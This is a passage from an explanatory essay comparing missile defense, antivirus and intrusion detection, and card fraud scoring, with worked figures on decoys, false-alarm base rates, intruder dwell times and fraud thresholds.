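The attacker's best answer is decoys. After the engines stop, the missile releases the warhead, which is about a meter long, along with balloons made of thin aluminized plastic. The balloons weigh very little, but in space they keep pace with the warhead. The defender's radars detect a cloud of objects that also includes the spent rocket stage and other debris. The balloons' metal coating reflects radar waves, on the same principle as Window, and the attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon that radar has trouble distinguishing from the empty ones. Infrared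 sensors could look for temperature differences, but a small heater can warm an empty balloon to match. The attacker can also make every balloon slightly different, so that the defender does not know what a typical decoy looks like.

The defender has to launch its interceptors before it can tell warheads from decoys. The kill vehicle's own sensor detects the objects only about a minute before impact, as points of light, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. If the kill vehicle hits an empty balloon, the defender may not find out that the warhead is still coming. This undermines shoot-look-shoot, the cheapest way to use interceptors, in which the defender fires once, checks the result and fires again only if necessary. Without a reliable check, the defender has to fire several interceptors at everything that might be a warhead.

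An attacker could also blind some missile-tracking radars with a nuclear explosion. A one-megaton explosion 400 km above the Earth would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 km wide, and these radars could not track anything in or behind it.

The terminal phase begins when the warhead reenters the atmosphere, less than a minute before it explodes. The air slows the decoy balloons and reveals the warhead, but only in the last ten seconds or so. An interceptor must start close to the target, so each site can protect only one city or base. Because the attacker can concentrate its warheads on a few targets, the defender needs enough interceptors at every place worth attacking.

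### How many warheads get through

Suppose an attacker launches 100 warheads and the defender fires four interceptors at each. Every interceptor has a 57% chance of hitting and a 43% chance of missing. If the shots are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.43⁴, or about 3.4%. On average 3.4 warheads get through, and the chance of stopping all 100 is about 3%.

The shots would probably not be independent, because the interceptors share a design and depend on the same radars. Suppose a shared error makes every interceptor miss in one attack out of ten. To keep the overall hit rate at 57%, each interceptor must hit about 63% of the time in the other nine. About 1.8 warheads then get through in a typical attack, but all 100 get through in the tenth, so the average across all ten is 11.6. Firing eight interceptors at each warhead would stop nearly every warhead in the nine typical attacks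 but still none in the tenth. In the extreme case, where the four interceptors aimed at a warhead always hit or miss together, the last three add nothing and an average of 43 warheads get through.

Decoys have an even larger effect. Suppose the shots are independent again, but each warhead travels with nine decoys that the defender can't distinguish from it. The defender now has 400 interceptors for 1,000 objects. If it fires one interceptor at each of 400 objects, it will aim at about 40 real warheads and destroy 23 of them, so 77 get through. It would need 4,000 interceptors to fire four at every object.

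The attacker could also skip decoys and double its warheads to 200. The defender can then fire only two interceptors at each, and 37 warheads get through. To restore four shots per warhead, the defender must buy another 400 interceptors. Current American interceptors cost about $70 million each, so four cost $280 million. The American Physical Society estimates that an attacker can add a missile for about $20 million, based on the price of the American Minuteman III. That makes the cost-exchange ratio 14 to 1 against the defender, even if the extra missile carries a single warhead and no decoys.

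### From Safeguard to the Strategic Defense Initiative

In the 1950s the United States built a network of radars, computers, fighters and anti-aircraft missiles to stop Soviet bombers. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, before much of the network was working, and the network could not stop ICBMs. American engineers then designed interceptors with nuclear warheads of their own, which did not need to hit their targets directly.

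In 1969 President Richard Nixon turned a planned defense of cities into Safeguard, a system to protect missile silos. Silos were easier to defend because a silo field can lose many of its missiles and still have enough for retaliation, while a city's defense fails if one warhead gets through. The army built one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, with 100 interceptors of two types. Spartan was meant to destroy warheads in space. Sprint was smaller and so fast that the army could launch it after the atmosphere had removed the decoys. The site depended on a few large radars that an attacker could target first, and Spartan's own explosions might have blinded them. Safeguard became fully operational on 1 October 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to shut it down, and the army did so within months.

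By then a treaty had limited how far Safeguard could expand. The Soviet Union had put interceptors around Moscow, and the United States had begun to put several warheads on each missile, partly to overwhelm them. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, each country agreed to have no more than two sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site. The negotiators hoped that limits on defense would remove a reason to build more offensive weapons. The treaty did restrain defenses, but both countries kept adding warheads, and each eventually had more than 10,000 strategic ones.

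President Ronald Reagan wanted the United States to stop relying on deterrence. In March 1983 he asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit.

Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, proposed a test for such a system in February 1985. The system had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that extra defense had to cost less than the extra offense needed to overcome it (a cost-exchange ratio below 1). Otherwise the Soviet Union could cancel each American improvement for less than it had cost, and would have good reason to.

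The program's most developed idea was Brilliant Pebbles, a fleet of thousands of small interceptors in low orbit. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that it would pass Nitze's test against the Soviet SS-18, a large missile with ten warheads. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) reexamined their calculation. Canavan and Teller gave the interceptors 600 seconds to reach each missile, including the time the missile would spend releasing its warheads. But the SS-18's engines burned for only about 250 seconds, and an interceptor that arrived near the end of the 600 seconds would reach the missile after it had released most of its warheads.

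Another physicist, Richard Garwin, objected at the time that the Soviets could build a missile that burned out in 100 seconds and weighed only 5% more. A study that year at Lawrence Livermore, the laboratory where the idea of Brilliant Pebbles originated, estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Pebbles at about a fortieth of the Pebbles' cost. The government canceled the program in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

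### Ground-based Midcourse Defense

President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and ordered a defense against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. The resulting system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. To meet a 2004 deadline, the Pentagon exempted it from the usual rule of testing a weapon before buying it. The Pentagon put most of the interceptors in their silos before their design had passed an interception test.

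According to the American Physical Society, the system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, or 55%. At that rate, 4.1 of the 100 warheads in the example would get through instead of 3.4. Twenty tests are too few to establish the true hit rate, because a system that hits anywhere from about a third to three quarters of the time could easily produce the same record. In the example, 20 warheads would get through at the low end of that range and 0.4 at the high end.

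The tests were also easier than a real attack. The testers timed every successful test so that the sun would light up the target against a dark sky. Any decoys they used were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and they programmed the kill vehicle to look for the difference. Only two tests used targets with the range of an ICBM, and none involved several missiles at once. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the system would cope with good decoys.

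In a real attack, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each suspicious object, so the 44 interceptors could engage about ten objects. The Pentagon plans to add 21 new interceptors, each with several kill vehicles, at more than half a billion dollars apiece, including development. These can hit more objects, but the defense must still identify which objects are warheads.

### Golden Dome and interceptors in orbit

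In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defense against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The program, now called Golden Dome, revived the idea of interceptors in orbit.

Golden Dome's first goals are more modest. In September 2026 Michael Guetlein, the general in charge, said it would give priority to defending against attacks by smaller hostile states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect existing equipment. A second, due by 2035, will add newer technology such as lasers. The first large tests checked the software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

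In August, twelve companies passed ground tests of parts for the space interceptors. Flight tests begin in 2027, when each company must show that it can send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting a missile. The Pentagon has not yet decided whether to build a full fleet.

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May that a system capable of everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The two figures are probably for very different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on the Pentagon's design.

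Congress is also offering less money than the administration hoped for. The White House asked for about $17 billion for 2027, to come from a special budget bill that the Senate majority leader now thinks is unlikely to pass. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a draft bill from November, the bill would provide $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget. The program's deputy director said in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) that work continues for now with money from 2026.

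Interceptors in orbit are hard to use mainly because they keep moving. An interceptor in low orbit passes over North Korea in a few minutes and spends most of its time over places with no missiles to stop. The American Physical Society estimated that a defender would need about 1,600 interceptors to have one in range of each of four liquid-fuel missiles launched together from North Korea. This estimate assumes that every interceptor works and that a computer fires them automatically 65 seconds after the launch, and it leaves out the defense of Alaska and the northern parts of the rest of the United States. Allowing people 30 seconds to decide whether to fire raises the number to about 2,200.

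Solid-fuel missiles are harder to reach because they burn out sooner. Against ten of them, the study estimates that a defender would need about 16,000 interceptors with automatic firing, or 36,000 with 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. Critics of Golden Dome often quote 40,000, as in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*. That figure allows the same 30 seconds and covers the whole continental United States. Automatic firing would need far fewer interceptors, but a computer might mistake a peaceful space launch for an attack and fire over China or Russia.

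Stein and colleagues, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in September 2026, used a simpler method to estimate how many interceptors a defender needs. If a North Korean missile burns for 100 seconds, less time than any of North Korea's current missiles, and the defender fires after 30 seconds, the interceptor has 70 seconds left. At 4 km per second it can travel 280 km, so it covers a circle of about 246,000 square km. But the orbiting interceptors are spread over every part of the Earth between 42.9 degrees north and south, about 347 million square km, so only about one in 1,400 is in range at any moment. FPRI calculates that stopping four missiles launched together takes 5,646 interceptors, which would cost $24 billion to build and launch, plus almost $5 billion a year to replace the ones that wear out or fall out of orbit.

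The same method gives 27,319 interceptors and an initial cost of $118 billion for defending against a field of 110 Chinese silos, whose missiles probably burn for about 190 seconds. China has two other large silo fields, but the same satellites would also pass over them.

These estimates favor the defender in several ways. In the model, interceptors reach full speed instantly, only one is needed for each missile, and each costs $1.3 million, while the navy pays nearly $30 million for its most advanced ship-based interceptor. Even so, the defense fails Nitze's test by a wide margin. Each additional North Korean missile at the same site would require the United States to spend about $6 billion on interceptors. If the missile costs $20 million, the cost-exchange ratio is about 300 to 1. For the Chinese field, it is about 50 to 1. The American Physical Society, using higher prices, put the ratio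 for North Korea at about 1,000 to 1.

### The case for missile defense

Supporters argue that a defense can be useful without stopping a large attack. North Korea probably has more than a dozen liquid-fuel ICBMs, and it might fire only one or two. If each interceptor had a 57% chance of stopping a warhead and failures were independent, four interceptors would stop a single warhead 97% of the time. The Pentagon's testing office concluded in 2024 that the existing system could defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. An unfavorable cost-exchange ratio also matters less against a much poorer opponent, and the American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's.

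A limited defense could also make threats less effective. A North Korean leader who can't be sure that a missile will arrive has less to bargain with, and an American president who has some protection may feel less pressure to strike first in a crisis. These are good arguments as long as North Korea's countermeasures stay simple. In June 2024 North Korea tested what it described as a missile with three warheads and a decoy. The test probably failed, but it suggests that the country is working on better countermeasures.

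Some supporters want protection against Russia and China as well. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) argues that defenses can help deter an attack and save lives if deterrence fails. An enemy planning to kill the president and destroy a few command posts would not know which of its warheads would get through, so it would have to launch a larger attack and accept a greater risk of retaliation. Like Safeguard, such a defense could be useful even if it let many warheads through. Stopping even a third of a large attack might save tens of millions of people.

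How long these benefits would last depends on how Russia and China respond. Russia has announced several weapons designed to get past American defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. If Russia or China added enough warheads to make up for those the United States could stop, Americans would be no safer than before. Supporters of missile defense can reply that both countries had other reasons to expand their forces and might have done so anyway.

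The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) argues that space interceptors, which the United States once abandoned, may now be practical. The strongest reason is that commercial rockets have cut the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of about 20. SpaceX already operates more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, so a fleet of several thousand interceptors is no longer absurd. In 2025 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed a fleet of 2,000 for about $25 billion.

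Cheaper launch would reduce the defender's cost disadvantage but not eliminate it. In the FPRI estimates, each interceptor costs $1.3 million to build and about $3 million to launch. If launch were free, the cost-exchange ratio would fall from 300 to 1 to about 90 to 1 for the North Korean missiles, and from 50 to 1 to about 16 to 1 for the Chinese field. Attackers can also use cheap rockets to launch more missiles or to shoot down the satellites.

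Recent wars provide the best evidence that interception can work. On 13 April 2024, Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. About half failed on their own, and the American Physical Society estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted 60% to 80% of the rest. In June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 over twelve days, and Israeli officials said they had stopped about 86% of those they tried to intercept. Twenty years earlier, many critics had doubted that any defense could do so well in combat.

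The Iranian missiles were easier targets than ICBMs. They traveled at about 3 km per second, compared with more than 7 for an ICBM's warhead, and many of the interceptors met them inside the atmosphere, where balloon decoys don't work. Israel could also tolerate some failures. Its Iron Dome system, designed for small rockets, saves interceptors by not firing at rockets headed for open country, and a conventional warhead that gets through may destroy a building. If the warheads were nuclear, a defense that stopped 86 out of 100 would still lose up to 14 cities.

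## Antivirus software and intrusion detection since the 1980s

Antivirus software can be useful even though it regularly fails, because one infected computer does far less harm than one nuclear warhead. In 1984 Fred Cohen, an American graduate student, proved that it can never be perfect, because no program can tell every virus from every harmless program. Antivirus companies and virus writers have been adapting to each other ever since, much as British and German radar engineers did. But virus writers can study their opponents' technology more easily, since they can buy the latest antivirus software, whereas the British could not examine the latest German radar until a lost German crew landed in Suffolk.

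### Cohen's proof

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. When someone runs an infected program, the virus can access any file that person can change. If a colleague then runs a file it has infected, the virus can reach the colleague's files too.

Cohen proved that a perfect virus checker can't exist in the "Cure of Computer Viruses" section of his 1984 paper. Suppose a checker could examine any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus. An attacker could write a new program that runs a copy of the checker on its own code. If the answer is "virus," the program does nothing. If the answer is "harmless," it infects other files. The checker is wrong either way. Alan Turing had used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program can determine whether every other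 program will eventually stop.

Defenders can't avoid the problem by watching what a program does instead of reading its code. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run, fits the definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. A defender therefore has to decide which uses of an ability are legitimate. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar proofs for related tasks, such as determining whether a program contains behavior that waits for a trigger.

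The proof still leaves defenders many options, because it rules out only a checker that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A checker that rejects every program will never miss a virus. A more practical one might allow only programs on an approved list, which blocks most viruses but also any useful software that nobody has approved yet. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others. He also noted that a defender can always build a scanner for a particular virus, and that an attacker who knows how a scanner works can always write a virus to get past it. The only policy he could prove safe was isolation, which he thought unacceptable for people who want to use one another's work.

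### Scanners and viruses that change

By the late 1980s several companies were selling scanners that looked for signatures, which are byte sequences that occur in a known virus and are unlikely to occur anywhere else. When analysts received a sample of a new virus, they chose a signature and sent it to customers, whose scanners could then recognize every exact copy. This method required few resources and caused few false alarms, but it did not protect each virus's first victims. The lead time for each virus lasted until somebody noticed it, an analyst studied it and customers updated their software.

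Virus writers responded by encrypting most of the virus with a different key in each copy, so that the copies had no long sequence of bytes in common. Each copy still needed a short routine to decrypt the rest, and scanners could look for that. Polymorphic viruses then varied the routine as well. In 1992 toolkits appeared that let virus writers make their viruses polymorphic without having the skill to do it themselves.

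Antivirus companies responded to polymorphic viruses with emulation. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) calls one form of this generic decryption. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside a simulated computer, where it can't do any damage. A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can infect anything, so the scanner lets it do so and then searches the simulated memory for an ordinary signature.

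Emulation is slow, and customers switch the emulator off if they have to wait too long for a file to open. But an emulator that stops too early misses viruses. *Polymorphic virus detection module*, a patent from the 1990s, describes a separate component that determines how long to emulate each file.

Signatures also catch only viruses that somebody has already found. To catch new ones, companies added heuristics, rules that give a program points for features common in viruses, such as rewriting other programs. The software raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Many harmless programs, such as installers and updaters, have some of these features too, so a lower threshold catches more viruses but also blocks more legitimate software. Cohen had already noticed in 1984 that an attacker who knows the threshold can write a virus that stays below it.

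### Pooled data

By the late 2000s, attackers were generating new variants faster than analysts could study them, and antivirus companies had started collecting data from their customers' machines. Symantec, then one of the largest, asked customers for permission to record every program they downloaded. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) describes the resulting collection, which by March 2012 held 32 billion reports about roughly 300 million different files on 11 million machines.

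Symantec used these records to give unfamiliar files a reputation score. A program that a million people have used for a year is probably safe, whereas one that nobody has seen before deserves more suspicion. This made polymorphism partly a disadvantage for the attacker, because a virus that changes with every infection avoids matching any signature but also makes every copy a file with no history. New and specialized software also has no history, so rarity can't be the only test.

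Companies also trained machine-learning models on these collections. A developer gives the model many files that analysts have labeled as malicious or harmless, and the model learns which combinations of features distinguish them. The model can often recognize a new variant that shares no exact sequence of bytes with older ones. It runs partly on the company's servers, so the company can update it for every customer within minutes.

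Pooling attack data from many customers helps the defender because data from an attack on one customer can help protect the others. An attacker who wants to infect a million machines has to expose the virus to all of them, and any one might report it. A small business also benefits from data it could never have collected itself. Pooling helps much less against an attacker who targets only one company, because there may be no earlier victim to learn from.

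Attackers can also test a virus privately against commercial products and keep changing it until the products no longer detect it. Defenders can't test their products against a virus that nobody has released. Stefan Axelsson observed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that a company selling a detector can't keep its signatures secret from intruders, who will vary their techniques to avoid them. Keeping part of the detection model on the company's servers makes testing harder for attackers, since each test may give the company a copy of the new virus.

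Cohen also saw a danger in everyone using the same defense, because a single virus might then defeat it everywhere. Shared defenses can also fail without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The computers failed together because of the same rapid updating that makes pooled data useful.

### Denning's model

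Antivirus software mostly examines files. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not use a malicious file, so the defender has to look at behavior. In the early 1980s, few computers kept good enough records for this. Cohen examined several systems and was surprised that none recorded who owned a program when somebody else ran it.

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, set out a general method for detecting intrusions in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning assumed that somebody breaking into a computer would use it unusually. For example, guessing passwords causes many failed logins, and a virus causes programs to change more often than usual.

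In Denning's model, the computer records who did what to which file or program. From these audit records it builds a profile of each user's normal behavior, such as how many files the user opens in a day. It compares new activity with the profile and reports anything too far from normal. Suppose a clerk opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the system raises an alarm when the count is more than four standard deviations above the average. The clerk can open 80 files in a day without triggering an alarm, but an intruder who uses the clerk's account to copy 500 will trigger one.

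The method, now called anomaly detection, needs no signature and no knowledge of the flaw that let the intruder in. Banks use the same idea to score card payments. Its weakness is that unusual behavior is often innocent. Denning noted that, for any pattern of activity, at most one observation in 16 can lie more than four standard deviations from the average. Such observations are usually much rarer in real activity, but the bound is a weak guarantee for a system that examines thousands of actions a day. A patient intruder may also be able to change the profile gradually until the system treats the intrusion as normal.

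### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson showed how few false alarms a detector can produce and still be useful. His example is a small office network that produces a million audit records a day. An average break-in affects ten records, so he groups the records into 100,000 events of ten. Two are break-ins, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

Even if the detector catches every break-in and gives a false alarm for only one harmless event in 100,000, it produces about one false alarm a day alongside two real ones, so about a third of its alarms are false. If it catches only 70% of break-ins at the same false alarm rate, that share rises to about 42%. If it catches every break-in but gives a false alarm for one harmless event in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day alongside the two real ones.

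The false-alarm rate therefore matters much more than the detection rate. Axelsson cited studies of factories and power stations suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He then compared published test results with his target of one false alarm in 100,000. A few detectors came close, but several had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher, which would mean that only between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand was real. In the largest test, sponsored by the US military's research agency, the detectors also did much worse against attacks they had not seen before. Axelsson's estimate of two break-ins a day was a guess, but the conclusion holds for any network where attacks are a tiny share of the activity.

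One remedy is to wait for more evidence, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes policies that delay a response until further signals arrive. In the example with 100 false alarms a day, a second check with the same error rate would leave the two real alarms and about one false alarm every ten days. This works only if the two checks err independently. An administrator doing unusual but legitimate work at midnight might set off both, just as one shared error could make several interceptors miss the same warhead. Waiting also gives a real intruder more time.

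In 2010, machine learning worked well in product recommendations and spam filtering but was still rare in real intrusion-detection systems. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Researchers also had few realistic records to train and test on, and normal network traffic varies enormously. A false alarm can take an analyst hours to investigate, whereas a bad book recommendation wastes only a moment. Even a correct anomaly report may show only that something is unusual, leaving the analyst to work out whether it is an attack.

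These objections help explain why machine learning worked better in antivirus software than in intrusion detection. Antivirus companies can train their models on millions of labeled malicious files, while a company that wants to detect break-ins on its own network may have only a handful of past break-ins to learn from.

### How long attacks go unnoticed

Nobody knows what share of intrusions defenders stop, but there is some evidence on how long the successful ones remain hidden.

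Bilge and Dumitras used Symantec's download records to look for zero-day attacks that began between 2008 and 2011. They started with flaws that were already public, found the malicious files that exploited each one, and searched the records for the first appearance of any of those files. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew of them, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, with a range of 19 days to 30 months.

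Attackers who knew of a secret flaw had a long lead time, and most of them used the flaw sparingly. Fifteen of the 18 attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. Once a flaw was public, the number of attacks using it grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Publicity let defenders write patches and signatures, but other attackers also learned of the flaw, and users who were slow to install the patch suffered for it.

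The study covers only Windows software and Symantec customers, and its method missed 24 of the 31 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had found in those years. It also can't count flaws that nobody discovered. Some attacks may have begun before the records did, which would make the true durations longer. The pattern of early use has continued. Kutscher (2026), a vice president at the Google-owned security company Mandiant, reports in a summary of *M-Trends 2026* that in the company's 2025 data, on average, attackers began exploiting flaws an estimated seven days before the patch came out.

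Mandiant investigates break-ins, and its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) includes the median dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects it.

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Victims who found the intruder themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

Some of the fall from more than a year to two weeks probably reflects real gains by defenders. When victims found the intruder themselves, the median fell from 56 days in 2015 to 9 in 2025. The share of intrusions lasting more than a year also fell, from 19% in 2018 to 6% in 2025.

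But dwell time also falls when attackers finish sooner. A spy wants to stay hidden for years, while a criminal who encrypts a company's files may need only a few days before announcing the attack with a ransom note, which Mandiant counts as detection. These notes explain little of the fall, because only 14% of victims in 2025 learned of the intrusion that way. Without those cases, the 2025 median would still be between 9 and 26 days. It is harder to say how many of the intruders that victims found quickly were already making themselves obvious.

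Intruders who try to stay hidden still go undetected much longer than others. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false identities. Mandiant thinks the number of such cases explains the recent rise in the overall median from 11 days to 14. According to the shorter edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intrusions that used the hidden program BRICKSTORM went undetected for 393 days on average. The intruders put it on network equipment that can't run the usual security software. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so when they find such an intruder, they can no longer see how it got in.

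The series covers Mandiant's cases from each year, and the mix of clients and attackers has changed since 2011. Like the zero-day study, it omits intruders nobody has found. AI had little to do with the latest figures. Kutscher wrote that the company did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most still came from ordinary human and organizational failures.

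He advises defenders to rely less on lists of known malicious files and addresses and more on detecting unusual behavior, which is close to what Denning proposed in 1987. Defenders now have far more data and computing power for this, but they still face the problem Axelsson described: attacks are so rare compared with normal activity that even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections.

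### Ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. It featured in 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. In 44% of those cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, and in 41% from its own staff or software. When attackers announced themselves, in ransomware cases or other kinds of extortion, they had typically been inside the victim's systems for seven days, up from five in 2024.

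Defenders also have less time to act on an early warning. One group of criminals often breaks in and passes the access to another, which extorts the victim. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. An analyst who waits for a second alarm may be too late to keep the second group out.

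These figures can't show whether ransomware attackers are winning overall. The RAF knew how many bombers it had sent to Germany and how many were missing, so it could calculate a loss rate. Mandiant sees mainly the attacks that got far enough for somebody to call for help. If antivirus software stopped 99 attacks out of 100, those 99 would not appear in Mandiant's statistics.

A company with good backups can restore its files after a ransomware attack without paying, so attackers now look for the backups and delete them first. They also attack the systems that control passwords and virtual machines, which the company would need to rebuild everything else. Kutscher recommends keeping backups separate from the company's main login system, in storage where no one can alter them. Cohen thought complete isolation was the only safe policy. Few companies could accept that, but they can partly isolate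 their backups.

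## Card fraud detection since the 1990s

In the early 1990s, banks began using neural networks, a type of machine-learning model, to detect fraudulent card payments. Criminals now use AI too. Card companies know better than antivirus companies how often their defenses fail, because people who notice a payment they did not make usually ask for their money back. In 2024, fraud losses worldwide were about 6.4 cents per $100 spent or withdrawn with cards. Card losses have stayed at a level the industry can afford, but criminals have increasingly turned to frauds that are harder for banks to detect.

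### How a bank scores a payment

When a customer taps a card in a shop, the terminal sends the card number, the amount and the shop's identity to the shop's bank. That bank passes them through a network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card, which has a fraction of a second to approve or decline the payment.

The issuing bank's computer first turns the payment into features, which are numbers that a model can use. Some describe the payment itself, such as the amount and the type of shop. Others compare it with the cardholder's history, such as the number of payments on the card in the past hour, or whether the customer had time to travel from the last shop. The history is useful because buying $900 of electronics at 3 a.m. may be normal for one customer and very odd for another.

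The model combines the features into a score, which the bank can convert into a probability of fraud. Its developers train it on past payments labeled as fraudulent or genuine, and most of the labels come from customers' complaints. Fraud is rare, so card issuers face the same base-rate problem as companies looking for intruders. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) counts 17 million fraudulent payments in 2024 among 111 billion made with European cards, or about one in 6,500.

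The bank approves a payment if its fraud score is below a threshold. If the score is higher, the bank can decline the payment, ask for more proof (such as a code sent to the customer's phone), or approve it and call the customer afterwards. The bank may never learn whether a payment it declined was fraudulent, so some of the most suspicious payments are never labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. A bank can reduce this problem by deliberately approving a few of them.

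Virus writers can buy antivirus software and test against it in private, but card fraudsters can't buy a copy of the bank's model. They also rarely know how the card's owner normally spends. They can try a payment and see what happens, but if it fails they may lose the use of the stolen card. Banks also keep their methods secret. The statisticians Bolton and Hand explained in 2002 that describing the methods publicly in detail would help criminals evade them, but also that secrecy about data and results makes the methods hard to assess.

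### The first neural networks

Before neural networks, banks used simple rules. Mellon Bank in the United States flagged any card with more than four payments in a day, regardless of who owned it. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reported in 1993 that Mellon's system had flagged up to 1,000 payments a day. Staff phoned about 150 cardholders a day and found one fraud a week.

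Mellon replaced the rules with a neural network from Nestor. Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly described a test of it in *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network* (1994). They trained the network on labeled examples of several kinds of fraud, including stolen cards, counterfeits and mail-order purchases, and tested it on all account activity from the following two months. The network detected about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the rules did, with about a twentieth of the false alarms.

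According to American Banker, the network flagged about 400 accounts a day, and 120 phone calls uncovered four frauds. Mellon had previously needed about 1,000 calls to find one fraud and now needed 30. Roughly 99 of every 100 flagged accounts were still false alarms, but this was tolerable because checking one took only a phone call. Mellon expected its fraud losses for 1993 to fall by 40%.

The best-known system was Falcon, which the San Diego company HNC introduced in September 1992. HNC had started with government research contracts, and its chief executive said its networks had originally looked for tanks hidden among boulders and trees. Falcon rated each account with two models, one trained on fraud data from all of HNC's clients and one based on the cardholder's own activity. Colonial National Bank said Falcon had cut its losses by as much as 50% on counterfeit cards and cards that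 never reached the customer. A system cost between $250,000 and $2 million and, according to HNC and its customers, usually paid for itself within a year.

Competing banks had to cooperate to pool their data. Machine Learning Times says they agreed because almost 1% of credit card transactions were fraudulent. That seems too high, because FICO, which later bought HNC, says in its *Infographic* that American credit card losses were 18 cents per $100 in 1992. By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used Falcon, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*.

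FICO also says that American losses had fallen to 5.2 cents per $100 by 2012. Falcon probably contributed to the decline, but banks introduced other defenses in the same years, such as making customers phone to activate a new card. The early results also came from companies selling the systems and from banks that had just bought them. Mellon's figures are the most convincing because the bank could compare its own staff's work before and after the change.

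### Why a bank lets some fraud through

Suppose approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $200, and declining a good one costs it $5 in lost fees and annoyed customers. If the chance of fraud is *p*, approving costs 200*p* on average and declining costs 5(1 − *p*). Declining is cheaper only when *p* is more than 5/205, or about 2.4%.

Now suppose 10,000 payments each have a 1% chance of being fraudulent. Approving them all loses $20,000 on the 100 frauds. Declining them all costs $49,500, because the bank turns away 9,900 honest customers. The bank should therefore approve them all, even though it expects about 100 frauds. At the break-even threshold, it turns away 40 honest customers for every fraud it stops.

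The threshold depends on the size of the payment. The bank should decline a payment at a 0.25% chance of fraud if it would lose $2,000, but only at a 20% chance if it would lose $20. Fraudsters therefore have a reason to make many small payments, which is roughly what has happened in Britain. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, the average remote purchase fraud using stolen card details fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and similar checks with lowering the average.

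A passcode gives the bank a cheaper option than declining. Suppose asking for one stops 90% of fraud but costs an average of 50 cents per honest customer, because a few give up. With the same $200 and $5 as before, the bank should approve without a check when the chance of fraud is below about 0.28%, ask for a code between 0.28% and 18%, and decline above that. Losses fall, but some fraud still gets through in the first two groups.

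A better model also helps, because it separates fraudulent payments from good ones more clearly, but only a perfect model could eliminate fraud without turning away honest customers. The fraud that remains under the cheapest policy is the bank's managed loss rate.

### Fraud losses per $100

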